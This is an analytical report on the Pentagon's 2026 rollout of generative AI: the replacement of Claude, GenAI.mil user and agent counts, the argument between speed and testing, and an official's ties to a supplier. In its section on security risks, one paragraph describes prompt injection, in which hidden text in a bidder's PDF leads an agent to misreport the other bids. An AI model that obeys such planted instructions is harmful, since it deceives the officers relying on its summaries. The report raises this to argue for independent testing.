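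Oddly, ChatGPT took 203 days to reach GenAI.mil, which handles less sensitive data than the classified networks. Size may be part of the reason, since GenAI.mil has to be ready for up to three million people. Urgency may also matter, because the department had set itself a deadline to remove a tool that people used every day on the classified networks, while GenAI.mil already had Gemini.

### Replacing Claude

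Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to get through the Pentagon's classified approval process, in late 2024. Its model, Claude, worked inside other software, including the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine intelligence data for commanders and support targeting. Kahn told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. Claude summarized large amounts of raw information and was not connected to any weapon.

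On 27 February 2026, after the government and Anthropic failed to agree on limits to military use, Trump told government agencies to stop using the company's products. According to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally applies to foreign firms, and gave it six months to hand over its work to another provider. That put the deadline in late August.

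A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. Adapting what people have built around the model is harder. Engineers have to disconnect Claude from each piece of software separately, get the replacement through security review, and rebuild the connections. Instructions that worked well with one model may also work badly with another, so the people with the most elaborate setups have the most to redo.

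Users who switch models have to relearn what to check, because every model makes its own kinds of mistakes. Someone who has spent months with Claude knows which of its answers need a second look. Kahn worries that people will keep watching for Claude's errors while the new model makes different ones. She also sees a benefit in having several models, because users who compare the models' answers soon notice that none of them is always right.

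In mid-March Stanley said the department would need more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some parts of the military moved sooner. Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Janes on 20 March that his service would not use Claude in Maven.

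Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model in May despite the ban. According to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026), parts of the agency had lost access to Mythos 5, the model's successor, by late June.

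Michael gave the fullest progress report on 10 September. He told reporters that about 90% of the classified work, including everything on Maven, had moved to other models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him but doesn't explain what the 90% measures. It could be a share of systems, of users or of the questions they ask. If the remaining systems had the most complicated connections to Claude, the last 10% could take much more than a tenth of the effort.

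By then the department had missed the six-month deadline by two weeks, counting from Hegseth's order, or by a few days, counting from the formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March. About a tenth of the work was left. This is a small delay for a change of this size. Before the May agreements, Michael had said he was "pretty confident" of finishing on time without major disruption, Federal News Network reported.

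Michael also said the switch had improved the tools, and that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. That contradicts what Reuters heard from users in the spring. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI released new models in between and the comparison may be with an older Claude. But Michael led the negotiations that broke down, and he offered no test results. He was more convincing when he said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the supplier could just as easily have fallen behind its competitors.

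A court could still have complicated the move. A federal judge in California had blocked some of the government's actions against Anthropic, and a second case was before an appeals court in Washington. The appeals court upheld the ban on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling removed the department's most immediate legal reason to keep Claude or bring it back.

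### Where GenAI.mil fits in

In its May release, the department cites GenAI.mil as proof of how fast it can spread AI. More than 1.3 million people used the platform in its first five months. This suggests that staff will try a chatbot when given one, but because all of that use was on unclassified networks, it doesn't show whether the classified networks have the servers, approvals and cleared engineers to offer the same thing.

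The release also doesn't say that GenAI.mil itself will move to those networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* reported that the new tools would be available through GenAI.mil. An official may have told the reporter this, but the release doesn't support it. A company can put a model on SIPRNet in Maven or another program even if no version of GenAI.mil runs there.

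Officials want a classified version of GenAI.mil. Hegseth set that goal in January, and a Pentagon official confirmed it to German in April but would not discuss a timeline or the design. Andrew Mapes of the CDAO told Federal News Network that his office planned to modernize the platform at IL5, IL6 and IL7, and that he expected more models "within the next few months". The next two, ChatGPT and Grok, came four months later and only at IL5.

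On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said the department was going to bring frontier models to SIPRNet, JWICS and special access programs, according to Harper. Special access programs are so sensitive that a top secret clearance isn't enough to get in, and each keeps its own list of people who may know about it. They may be the hardest places to put a commercial model, because each program could need its own walled-off copy and its own approved staff. Mazol did not say that the models would arrive through GenAI.mil. Almost five months after the agreements, he still described the expansion as something to come.

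Maven is the clearest example of the new models being used on classified data. Harper reported in September, citing a Pentagon official, that more than 100,000 people use it. That is about one for every 17 people who have tried GenAI.mil. The figure covers the whole Maven system, so some of those users may never use its language models. Maven is also a specialist tool that can help an intelligence officer make sense of reports about a target. But staff like Moore's team at Central Command, who do nearly all their work on the secret network, SIPRNet, also have to write memos and prepare meetings. For that they would need something like GenAI.mil on SIPRNet.

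## The case for speed and the case for caution

Hegseth, Michael and Stanley want the department to adopt AI about as fast as companies release it. Their critics include Senator Elizabeth Warren, several researchers and some former officials. Most of them accept that the military needs AI but doubt that the department can check what it is deploying.

### Decision superiority

Officials often say they hope to gain "decision superiority", a phrase the War Department used when it announced the May agreements. The phrase dates back to at least 2000, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff used it in *Joint Vision 2020*, a paper meant to guide the principles by which the armed services fight together. They defined it as reaching better decisions, and acting on them, faster than an opponent can react.

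Suppose a ship's crew sees ten incoming objects, three missiles and seven decoys. The crew has decision superiority if it picks out the missiles and fires at them before they arrive. Firing instantly at three decoys would be useless. The Joint Chiefs also warned, much as critics of the AI-first strategy do now, that better information does not automatically produce better decisions, because training, experience and organization matter too.

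The day before GenAI.mil opened, Michael himself described AI as a route to decision superiority because it extends what people can do beyond the capacity of any one analyst (Vincent, 2025, *An early look at the Pentagon's plan to deliver AI at scale*). After the May agreements, he spoke of "absolute decision superiority" and "an unfair advantage", which Warren (2026) quoted in a letter to Hegseth. Stanley prefers "decision advantage", the term in his official CDAO biography, but he probably means the same thing.

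### The argument for speed

The White House wrote in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that the US must "aggressively adopt AI" in its armed forces to remain the world's leading military power, according to Fortune. Hegseth and his officials have since made a fuller argument, which rests on three premises:

1. Rivals, above all China, are adopting AI for war.
2. The side that turns data into decisions faster wins.
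3. Commercial models are the quickest way for the US to become that side.

They conclude that delay costs more than error.

Michael points to China and the war in Ukraine, where he sees a "robot-on-robot front line", as evidence of the threat from rivals. According to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026), the New York Times reported in April that China's autonomous drones had alarmed Pentagon officials, who concluded that the US was behind.

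*Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 May, cites estimates that the Chinese state has put $150–300 billion or more into energy and computing for AI over recent decades, compared with tens of billions in coordinated US federal spending. But Stanley also said that American companies spent over $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. If both figures are right, the US is not short of investment, and the worry would have to be that its military makes poor use of what its companies build.

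Officials disagree about whether the Pentagon adopts AI too slowly. Stanley told the subcommittee that US forces "excel at adoption and fielding". Michael has said the department has historically deployed too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

The premise about faster decisions is easiest to defend when information quickly goes out of date. If a satellite photographs a missile launcher that will move within the hour, an analyst who sees the picture tomorrow is too late. Michael says the military collects more satellite intelligence than its people can analyze, and that a computer could probably get through it. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April that AI lets US forces "respond faster" and that they must stay ahead of every adversary at this. The premise is weaker for decisions that can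 wait. A commander choosing between two plans for next year gains little from having the options an hour sooner.

The argument for commercial models is mostly about scale. Michael named Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Google as companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars, and said the department was "just catching up". Stanley says the department should take advantage of this spending instead of trying to outspend the companies. He says his office can now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, which used to take years. It does this through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many of the usual purchasing rules.

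Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, questioned this premise before the current push. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) argues that AI's success in peaceful commerce may be a poor guide to its performance in combat. Companies work under the rule of law, while wars are rare, unpredictable and comparatively lawless. A model that predicts when a delivery truck needs repair can learn from thousands of similar trucks, and nobody is trying to fool it. An enemy will hide, lie and change tactics as soon as a pattern shows.

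Stanley answers that the department supplies two things companies lack, operational data at scale and the chance to refine systems in live conditions. But the department may not be able to use that data, because its contracts often fail to secure the rights to it, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Jordan Kane previously worked for the government's watchdog on Afghanistan reconstruction, and Hamza Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

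In the Department of War's strategy, Hegseth writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". AI researchers use "alignment" for how reliably a model does what people intend, and Hegseth presumably means this, though he doesn't define it. He also wants staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Michael said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

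Hegseth does not estimate either risk, and which is greater depends heavily on the task. If a chatbot on GenAI.mil puts the wrong date in a memo, a colleague can fix it. Withholding that chatbot from three million people for a year would probably do more harm than all such mistakes together. If a model gives a targeting team the wrong building and the team strikes it, nobody can undo the strike. Hegseth applies his judgment to the whole department, but it is convincing for most office work and much less so for targeting.

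Some outside experts support part of the case for speed. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown, told the Washington Examiner that the May agreements were "an inevitability" and "a necessity". She was endorsing access to the models, not looser checks on them. She also warned that staff accustomed to Claude may miss a new model's mistakes, a concern closer to the critics' position.

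### Stanley's case for delivering first

Stanley argues from his experience with Project Maven more than from the threat of China. GovCon Wire's *War Dept Shifting From AI Strategic Enablement to Delivery Focus, Says CDAO* (2026) reported that he told contractors at a conference on 18 March that the department was moving from enabling AI to delivering it. He called the earlier approach "piecemeal". New AI tools had sometimes taken two or three years to reach troops, and he wanted to cut that to a few months.

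He aims for about 80% success instead of perfection, then lets troops try the tool and complain about it. "They tell us what's wrong with it, we fix it, we deploy," he said.

He told Congress that the method came from Maven. When Maven began in 2017, intelligence analysts were spending up to sixteen hours a day watching drone video for small signs of a threat. The team trained software to flag objects of interest. The software worked, but it didn't help enough, because analysts were still moving between eight unconnected screens and pasting their findings into slides. A laboratory test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed this problem. The team sent engineers to sit with the troops and rebuilt the tools around how they made decisions.

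In Stanley's account, speed also improves quality, because real use exposes faults that planners miss. That is a good reason to put tools in front of users early, but users only report the faults they notice. A sergeant will complain if a chatbot is slow or can't open a file. She may not notice that its summary of a regulation omits a key exception, because the summary reads well without it. Stanley also didn't explain what the 80% measures. A draft that is 80% right saves an office worker time, but a tool that correctly identified 80% of 1,000 possible targets would get 200 wrong.

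Stanley told DefenseScoop that his office would use technology from the eight companies in the May agreements to build its next generation of tools. His team was also removing obstacles to running the most capable models on classified networks, including security approvals and a shortage of computing power. He said his biggest fear was "really not the adversary at this point". He was more worried about whether the department could keep up with demand from its own troops. That is a reasonable worry for the man running the service, but it is a different reason to hurry from the race with China that Hegseth describes.

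In September, Stanley responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). If the US stopped and China didn't, the US would lose ground and might gain little safety. But that argument applies only to a one-sided halt. It doesn't rule out a slowdown that several countries agree on and verify, as they have with some weapons. It also doesn't rule out continuing to buy AI while testing it properly, which is closer to what most of the Pentagon's critics are asking for.

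### Trusting the output too much

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, sees uses for these tools, including summarizing information, watching surveillance feeds and predicting when a helicopter needs maintenance. But she told the Associated Press that she is concerned about "automation bias", people's tendency to assume that machines work better than they do. She said the department has to move quickly enough to gain an advantage while also training operators not to over-trust the tools.

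Chatbots may make this bias worse, because they write equally well when they are right and when they are wrong. Kane and Chaudhry worry that recommendations with precise coordinates and a ranked list of targets will look like finished work. They cite HalluLens, a test on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. But HalluLens dates from 2025, and its questions make models answer from memory. Newer models with access to the right documents probably do much better, so these figures are a poor guide to what a GenAI.mil user should expect.

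Under questioning from Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, Hegseth told the Senate that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Stanley likewise says that his tools "amplify human judgment". These replies answer the fear of a machine that fires on its own, but not Toner's concern, because automation bias is a fault in how people decide. An officer who approves every recommendation on the screen without checking it is still making the decisions.

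Training is the better reply to concerns about over-trust. Stanley testified that by mid-May the department had trained more than 30,000 people on GenAI.mil, which then had over 1.2 million users. That is about one user in 40. Many of the others may need little training to draft an email, but that share is low if the department is relying on training to prevent over-trust.

### Who tests the models

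The critics' most concrete complaint is about testing. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check, independently of the people buying them, whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to about 45 and gave it seven days to make the change. Kane and Chaudhry report that the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list and hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

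In the memo ordering the cut, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that got in the way of delivering systems quickly. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, but he cut the office seven months before ordering a large increase in the number of AI systems that would need testing. His January strategy also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate.

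The CDAO has a Responsible AI Office that could do part of the job. Kane and Chaudhry write that it began building clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a government buyout program and a return-to-office order. This is apparently the office that the Government Accountability Office had already found badly understaffed. Meanwhile, the department relies heavily on benchmarks provided by suppliers, which have an obvious reason to choose tests on which their own models do well.

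Automation could in principle replace some of the missing testers. A War on the Rocks article (2025) argues against counting on this, because the department may end up with neither human testers nor reliable automated tools if it cuts the testers before the tools exist. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that no military would field a fighter jet without rigorous flight tests, so it shouldn't hand decisions to software untested in the confusion of real operations.

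The comparison is limited because a jet stays much the same for years after its tests, while a supplier may replace a chatbot within months. The department's first AI chief has argued that testing therefore can't be "one and done", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He said that in wartime an update shouldn't always have to go back to a central facility, and that units could have their own qualified testers. His proposal would suit Hegseth's 30-day rule better than the old system does, but the department would need to train many more testers.

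Kane and Chaudhry propose a compromise that separates the security approval, which determines whether a system would put the network at risk, from a capability evaluation, which determines whether the system does its job and how it fails. A secure model could still mistake a school bus for an army truck. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up the security approval by granting it provisionally and then monitoring the system, but they would keep the capability evaluation independent and never waive it.

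Kane and Chaudhry have a point about the security approval. They report that in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, nobody described an approval that took less than six months. That makes the approvals in under three months that newer AI companies described to Reuters look even more like exceptions. Kane and Chaudhry agree with Hegseth that many of the barriers he removed should have gone long ago. They also argue that testing helps adoption, since troops who don't trust a tool will work around it.

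The government has made some commitments on testing. On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that calls for standard testing methods and a reserve corps of outside technical experts. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it provides no funding for either, and it also requires new models to be deployed within about a month. Congress had separately authorized a testing "sandbox", a team to evaluate AI and a committee to assign responsibility for oversight. By mid-August all three deadlines had passed, and the department had set up none of them.

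### New security risks

Using the same models as everyone else also creates risks. One is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that rivals don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can copy much of what they want from the public versions. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that groups mainly based in China were distilling models on an industrial scale.

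A distilled copy of an American model reduces the American lead, and it might also help an enemy find inputs that fool the original. GenAI.mil's separate environments protect the department's data but can't prevent distillation, which happens on the public internet. In *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, Stassis (2026) reports Michael's position that protecting the models is the companies' job. The companies can block suspicious accounts, but they have to leave their products open to paying customers, so they will probably slow distillation rather than stop it. Officials could fairly reply that a short-lived lead is a reason to use each model quickly.

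Agents are also vulnerable to "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions inside a document that a model will read. A supplier bidding for a contract could, for example, put invisible text in a PDF telling the model to describe the other bids as incomplete. An agent that sorts bids might follow that instruction, and the officer reading its summary would see nothing wrong. Kane and Chaudhry want independent testers to attempt such attacks on every new version. The department does look for weaknesses before it launches a model, and the National Security Agency took part in preparing ChatGPT, for example. But those preparations took almost seven months, and the 30-day rule would give testers a fraction of that time to examine each new version.

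### Who answers for mistakes

Suppose an officer approves a strike after reading an AI summary that left out a report of civilians nearby. The officer made the decision, but a company built the model, the CDAO chose it, and somebody decided how much testing was enough. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the push for military AI leaves life-or-death choices to technologists instead of lawmakers, often in ways that outsiders can't see or challenge. Annett and Giordano also interpret Hegseth's plan as shifting who has the authority to decide.

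The department answers that it follows the law and that humans stay in charge. That makes the officer responsible, as has long been the case in the military. Holding the officer responsible is fair only if the officer had the time and information to spot the error. NSPM-11 doesn't specify who must ensure that the officer has both. One of its four pillars is "assurance", meaning that systems are reliable, controllable and lawful, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it names no office to provide it.

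Warren complains that Congress can't judge any of this from outside. On 6 July she asked Hegseth for the full text of the eight contracts, and asked how the department compares models' accuracy and checks targeting information that AI produces. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. She gave him until 20 July to respond, and the department doesn't appear to have published a reply.

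Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of a model's known weaknesses would help an enemy. But the department could describe its testing process without publishing the results, and it can brief members of Congress in private. Stanley offered his subcommittee a briefing on each of the seven projects. In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked Congress to write safeguards into the next annual defense bill.

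### Stanley's former employer

Stanley worked for Amazon Web Services from April 2024 until he took over the CDAO in January 2026. His job included helping US intelligence agencies move to the company's cloud, according to a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks officials' ties to industry. Less than four months after he left, Amazon Web Services was one of the eight companies in the May agreements. The CDAO's *Newsroom* page shows him speaking at the company's 2026 summit in Washington.

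Under federal ethics rules, officials should generally stay out of specific matters, such as a contract, that involve an employer they left within the past year, unless their agency authorizes them to take part. The watchdog's profile includes no reply from Stanley or information on whether he recused himself. The department doesn't appear to have addressed the question publicly either. He may well have a recusal or an authorization on file, since agencies often keep such arrangements internal.

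Nothing public suggests that Stanley steered the agreement to Amazon. The company had hosted classified work for years, including Claude, so the department would probably have included it regardless of who ran the CDAO. Hegseth also sees private-sector experience as a strength. Air University reported that when he announced the appointment, he said Stanley and a team drawn partly from industry were the right people to meet the president's AI goals. Stanley's impartiality will face a harder test when the department divides its classified computing among Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, because Stanley's office has a say in that decision. A published recusal would remove most of the doubt.

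The department's dependence on its suppliers is a separate concern because it can give officials a reason to shield those companies from lawsuits. The NAACP sued xAI over pollution from gas turbines in Mississippi that it says the company runs without permits to power a data center in the Memphis area. The government asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the suit. Stanley supported the request with a declaration that limiting the center's energy would impair the department's national security mission, according to the Revolving Door Project. He had no known personal stake in xAI.

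### The facts in dispute

Both sides want better decisions than an enemy can make. They disagree about what is more likely to prevent them, old tools or unchecked new ones, and that depends on several questions of fact:

- **What does a delay cost?** Officials have pointed to Chinese spending and Chinese drones, but not to a mission that suffered because a model was two months old. If rivals are close behind, a few weeks of testing could matter. If the main obstacle is how well units use AI, a newer model won't help much.
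- **Do the tools save as much time as officials say?** The case for accepting errors is weaker if people spend the time they save on checking the output.
- **Do people make better decisions with the tools, or only faster ones?** Stanley's case assumes that an analyst who is free of repetitive work will think harder about what remains. Toner's concern is that the analyst will think less.
- **How often are the models wrong on military tasks, and how often do users notice?** Stanley's method of fixing tools after release works only for errors that somebody catches.
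- **Can the department test a new version properly within 30 days?** This depends on how many testers it has and whether they can reuse earlier results. It has cut the first and published little about the second.

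## How much GenAI.mil is used and what time it saves

By September 2026, about 1.7 million people, more than half the department's workforce, had tried GenAI.mil, and one official estimated that half a million used it almost every day. Officials often cite the number of users when answering doubts about the platform. Use has grown fast for a tool less than a year old, and regular use suggests that people find it useful, but Hegseth also ordered everyone to use it. The department doesn't appear to have published any measurements of the time GenAI.mil saves or the quality of the work, and has offered only a handful of anecdotes as evidence of either.

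### The official counts

Most of the official counts are of unique users, meaning people who have used the platform at least once, including anyone who tried it once and never came back.

DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reports an early user count that a Pentagon official gave on 2 February. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026) includes an updated count from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in Michael's directorate, who spoke at a conference in April. Michael's figure for June was 1.5 million users (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). In early July, Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.

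| Date (2026) | Who gave the count | Count | Wording | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February | Unnamed Pentagon official | 1.1 million | "unique users" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | Jacob Glassman | More than 1.2 million | Discrete users (reporter's paraphrase) | DefenseScoop |
| 1 May | Press release | Over 1.3 million | "have used the platform" | War Department |
| 14 May | Cameron Stanley | Over 1.2 million | "users" | Stanley |
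| 12 June | Emil Michael | 1.5 million | "using AI every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | Press release | Over 1.6 million | "have used GenAI.mil" | CDAO |
| 30 June | Cameron Stanley | Almost 1.7 million | Users (headline) | Kelley |
| 22 September | James Mazol | 1.7 million | "have used GenAI.mil" | Harper |
| Reported 24 September | Top official, apparently Stanley | More than 2 million | Users in one week (headline) | Graham |

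The cumulative number of users grew fastest in the first eight weeks, right after Hegseth's order. Another 200,000 people joined over the next three months. A cumulative count can't fall, so the lower number in Stanley's May testimony was probably older than the one in the press release two weeks before.

The two September figures can't both be right as they stand, because 2 million users in one week is more than the 1.7 million reported for the platform's whole life. Mazol most likely repeated the total from the end of June, which would explain why it hadn't changed in twelve weeks even though ChatGPT and Grok had been added and may have attracted new people. Alternatively, the weekly figure may count people twice if they tried two models, or include people who only opened the site. Until the department explains the 2 million, 1.7 million is the safer figure for how many people have ever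 used GenAI.mil. No newer count appears to be public as of early December.

Officials also disagree about the size of the workforce. Mazol compared the 1.7 million users with 3 million personnel, or 57%. Michael uses a total of 3.5 million, which would lower the share to 49%. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, puts the same 1.7 million at just over 42% of the "total defense population", which implies about four million people. Glassman doubts that the share will ever reach 100%, because the department employs many mechanics and others who don't sit at a computer all day. Among office workers, the share is probably higher than all three figures.

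### The starting point of 80,000

News reports have described GenAI.mil's growth as nearly twentyfold. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, treated 80,000 as the number of users at the December launch. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, expressed the same increase as a percentage.

But the 80,000 were people who used generative AI anywhere in the department before GenAI.mil existed. Mazol dated the figure to the start of Trump's second term, in January 2025, when staff relied on what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Michael dated it to December 2025.

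Michael's date is hard to accept if the 80,000 includes everyone who had ever tried a chatbot, because NIPRGPT, the Air Force's tool, had attracted more than 700,000 users by the time it closed that month. The number of people who have ever used the department's own chatbots has grown from at least 700,000 to 1.7 million, or to at most about two and a half times the earlier figure.

The 80,000 may instead be an estimate of regular users. The right comparison would then be Mazol's half a million near-daily users, which makes the growth about sixfold. That is still a large increase in under two years, and probably a better sign of success than the twentyfold figure, because it would measure growth in regular users.

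### How often people use it

Michael said in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day". He was almost certainly giving a loose description of the number who had ever used the platform, which rose from 1.3 million on 1 May to 1.6 million on 23 June. Three months later, Mazol estimated that a third as many people used generative AI "pretty much every day".

The number of prompts, the questions and instructions that users type, is also too low to match what Michael said. In a LinkedIn post in May, his own office reported more than 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt every working day, they would have reached 57 million in under eight weeks, but GenAI.mil took about five months.

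The 57 million prompts average about 44 per user, or roughly two a week over those five months. The true weekly rate is a little higher because some people joined late. But 1.1 million of the 1.3 million users had joined by early February, and even counting only from then, the average is about three a week. Drafting one long document can easily take ten prompts, as the user asks for changes and corrections, so 44 prompts might mean four or five pieces of work since December for an average user.

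Use varies widely around the average, from people who use the platform constantly to people who tried it once. Half a million people sending one prompt every working day would have produced about 55 million prompts in five months, nearly the whole total. So there were probably far fewer than half a million daily users in the spring, unless most of them sent very few prompts and everyone else sent almost none. Use may well have grown by September, when Mazol gave his estimate. He was also speaking loosely, about people who "seem to be" using the technology that often.

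An undated history on the CDAO's website lists 1 million "unique active users" and nearly 40 million prompts, a similar average of about 40 per user. If both numbers date from early February, when the platform had just passed a million users, people sent nearly 40 million prompts in the first two months and only about 17 million in the next three. That would be a steep drop, but the website may combine numbers from different dates, so the evidence for it is weak.

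Uploads suggest steadier use. Users had uploaded over 6.9 million documents by the May post, or about five per user. By August the platform had processed more than 11 million, according to CNAS, or six to seven per user. If the two counts measure the same thing, uploads grew slightly faster than the number of users.

### How many agents people have built

Officials' counts of agents are less consistent. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026), an official said users had built over 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after Agent Designer became available. About two weeks later, the War Department announced that personnel had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents".

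The claim of "hundreds of thousands" of agents is probably wrong. Stanley, who runs the CDAO, told Congress on 14 May that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents. The CDAO repeated "hundreds of thousands" on 23 June, but one week later Stanley said there were more than 100,000 custom agents. The department may be counting an agent again each time another team starts using it, but it hasn't explained the difference. The 60,000 and 103,000 figures can both be right if people built many agents that they never deployed.

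Many of the agents appear to get little use. The official told Breaking Defense that users had run 1.1 million agent sessions by mid-April. A session is one person using one agent once. The total averages about 11 sessions per agent, but a popular agent can have thousands in a week, so a typical one must have had far fewer than 11. The official put the current rate at about 180,000 sessions a week, below the five-week average of 220,000, so use had apparently fallen a little after the first rush. The May post gave a total of 870,000 sessions, lower than the April count, so at least part of that post was probably out of date.

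The popular agents draft standard staff documents, such as after-action reports, which record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates of what an operation will require. A few well-made agents that thousands of people share may be more useful than 100,000 built to try out the tool. A list of the most-used agents would therefore be more informative than the total number of agents.

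### The time-saving cases

In its May release, the War Department wrote that people were "cutting many tasks from months to days", but named none of them. The CDAO used the same phrase in June when it announced plans to move GAMECHANGER, its policy search tool, onto GenAI.mil. It also wrote that GAMECHANGER often cut research time "from months down to hours", but gave no measurements for either claim.

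In the most detailed case, an unnamed Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used generative AI to write corps and division operations orders for Southern Command's region, Latin America and the Caribbean. These orders tell each unit what to do and when. The official said that writing them usually took nine to twelve months, but this time it took about six weeks.

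That saved roughly 33 to 46 weeks, and other Army cases suggest that faster drafting explains only a small part of the saving. Lieutenant Colonel Crystal Hines, the chief logistics officer of the 1st Armored Division, said that AI first drafts of operation orders save her team about five days of preparation, according to the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*. The corps is a larger headquarters and produced orders at two levels, so it had more to write. Even so, most of its nine to twelve months probably went on meetings, reviews and waiting for approval. The corps may have shortened those too, because the work was urgent or because it had extra help. The GenAI.mil Task Force did help the corps, though perhaps not on these orders.

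In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division described how AI helped draft an order. During an exercise in Louisiana, the staff talked through their plan for 20 minutes while software transcribed the discussion. Thirty minutes later they had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct Army format. The AI tool, which may not have been GenAI.mil, had learned the structure of Army orders and took the content from the transcript. The officers still had to come up with the plan and check the draft, but nobody had to type up the discussion.

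The other example officials often give is reports to Congress. Michael, imitating a delighted user, said in June that a report needing 200 hours of staff time could take five with AI. He didn't name the report or the office, and it is unclear whether the five hours include checking the draft. A yearly report that mostly updates last year's version is a nearly ideal task for a language model, so a large saving is plausible.

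Glassman told a similar story in April. He had asked a short-staffed team to write a required report with GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. He didn't name the report either. The only assessment he mentioned was the team's own, which they gave to the official who had told them to use the tool.

Even if Michael's figure is right, these reports are a small part of the department's work. Congress required about 1,400 of them in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Government Accountability Office figures that Rogelberg cites. If every report took 200 hours and AI saved 195 of those hours, the department would save about 273,000 hours a year, equal to the work of about 130 full-time employees in a workforce of three million.

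### What the cases leave out

None of these cases has a comparison group, such as a similar headquarters that wrote similar orders in the same months without AI. Officials also choose which cases to report, and they are unlikely to mention teams that lost time correcting bad drafts.

Some of the reported savings are in calendar time and others are in labor. The corps finished its orders in fewer weeks, but if it put twice as many people on the job, it saved much less labor than the drop in weeks suggests. Michael's 200 hours are labor, which is a better measure of efficiency, but only if he counts the hours people spend checking the output.

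Checking can use up much of the time saved. Suppose an officer needs ten hours to write a report, and a model produces a draft in a few minutes. If the officer then needs six hours to verify every figure and fix the mistakes, the saving is about four hours. An officer who skips the checking saves nearly ten, but the report may contain unnoticed errors. In a survey that measured only time saved, the officer who skipped the checking would appear more productive.

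The department doesn't appear to have published error rates for GenAI.mil or any outside review of the documents people write with it, though it may have some internally. Robert Malpass, a CDAO deputy, told a conference in the spring that a test team was evaluating the safety, trust and reliability of workflows that use AI, according to Breaking Defense. In June, when asked about mistakes, Michael said there was "risk in everything" and pointed to guardrails, written policies and training. By then 50,000 people had signed up for that training, about one for every 30 users, and there was a waiting list.

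Glassman said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with Microsoft Word. He has a point about the department as a whole, where too much else changes at once. For example, it has recently lost staff through a resignation program, while the war with Iran has added work. But measuring single tasks is much easier. The department could give a new feature to randomly chosen offices a few months before the others, and time how long both groups take to produce the same kinds of document. Reviewers who don't know which documents involved AI could grade them and count the errors.

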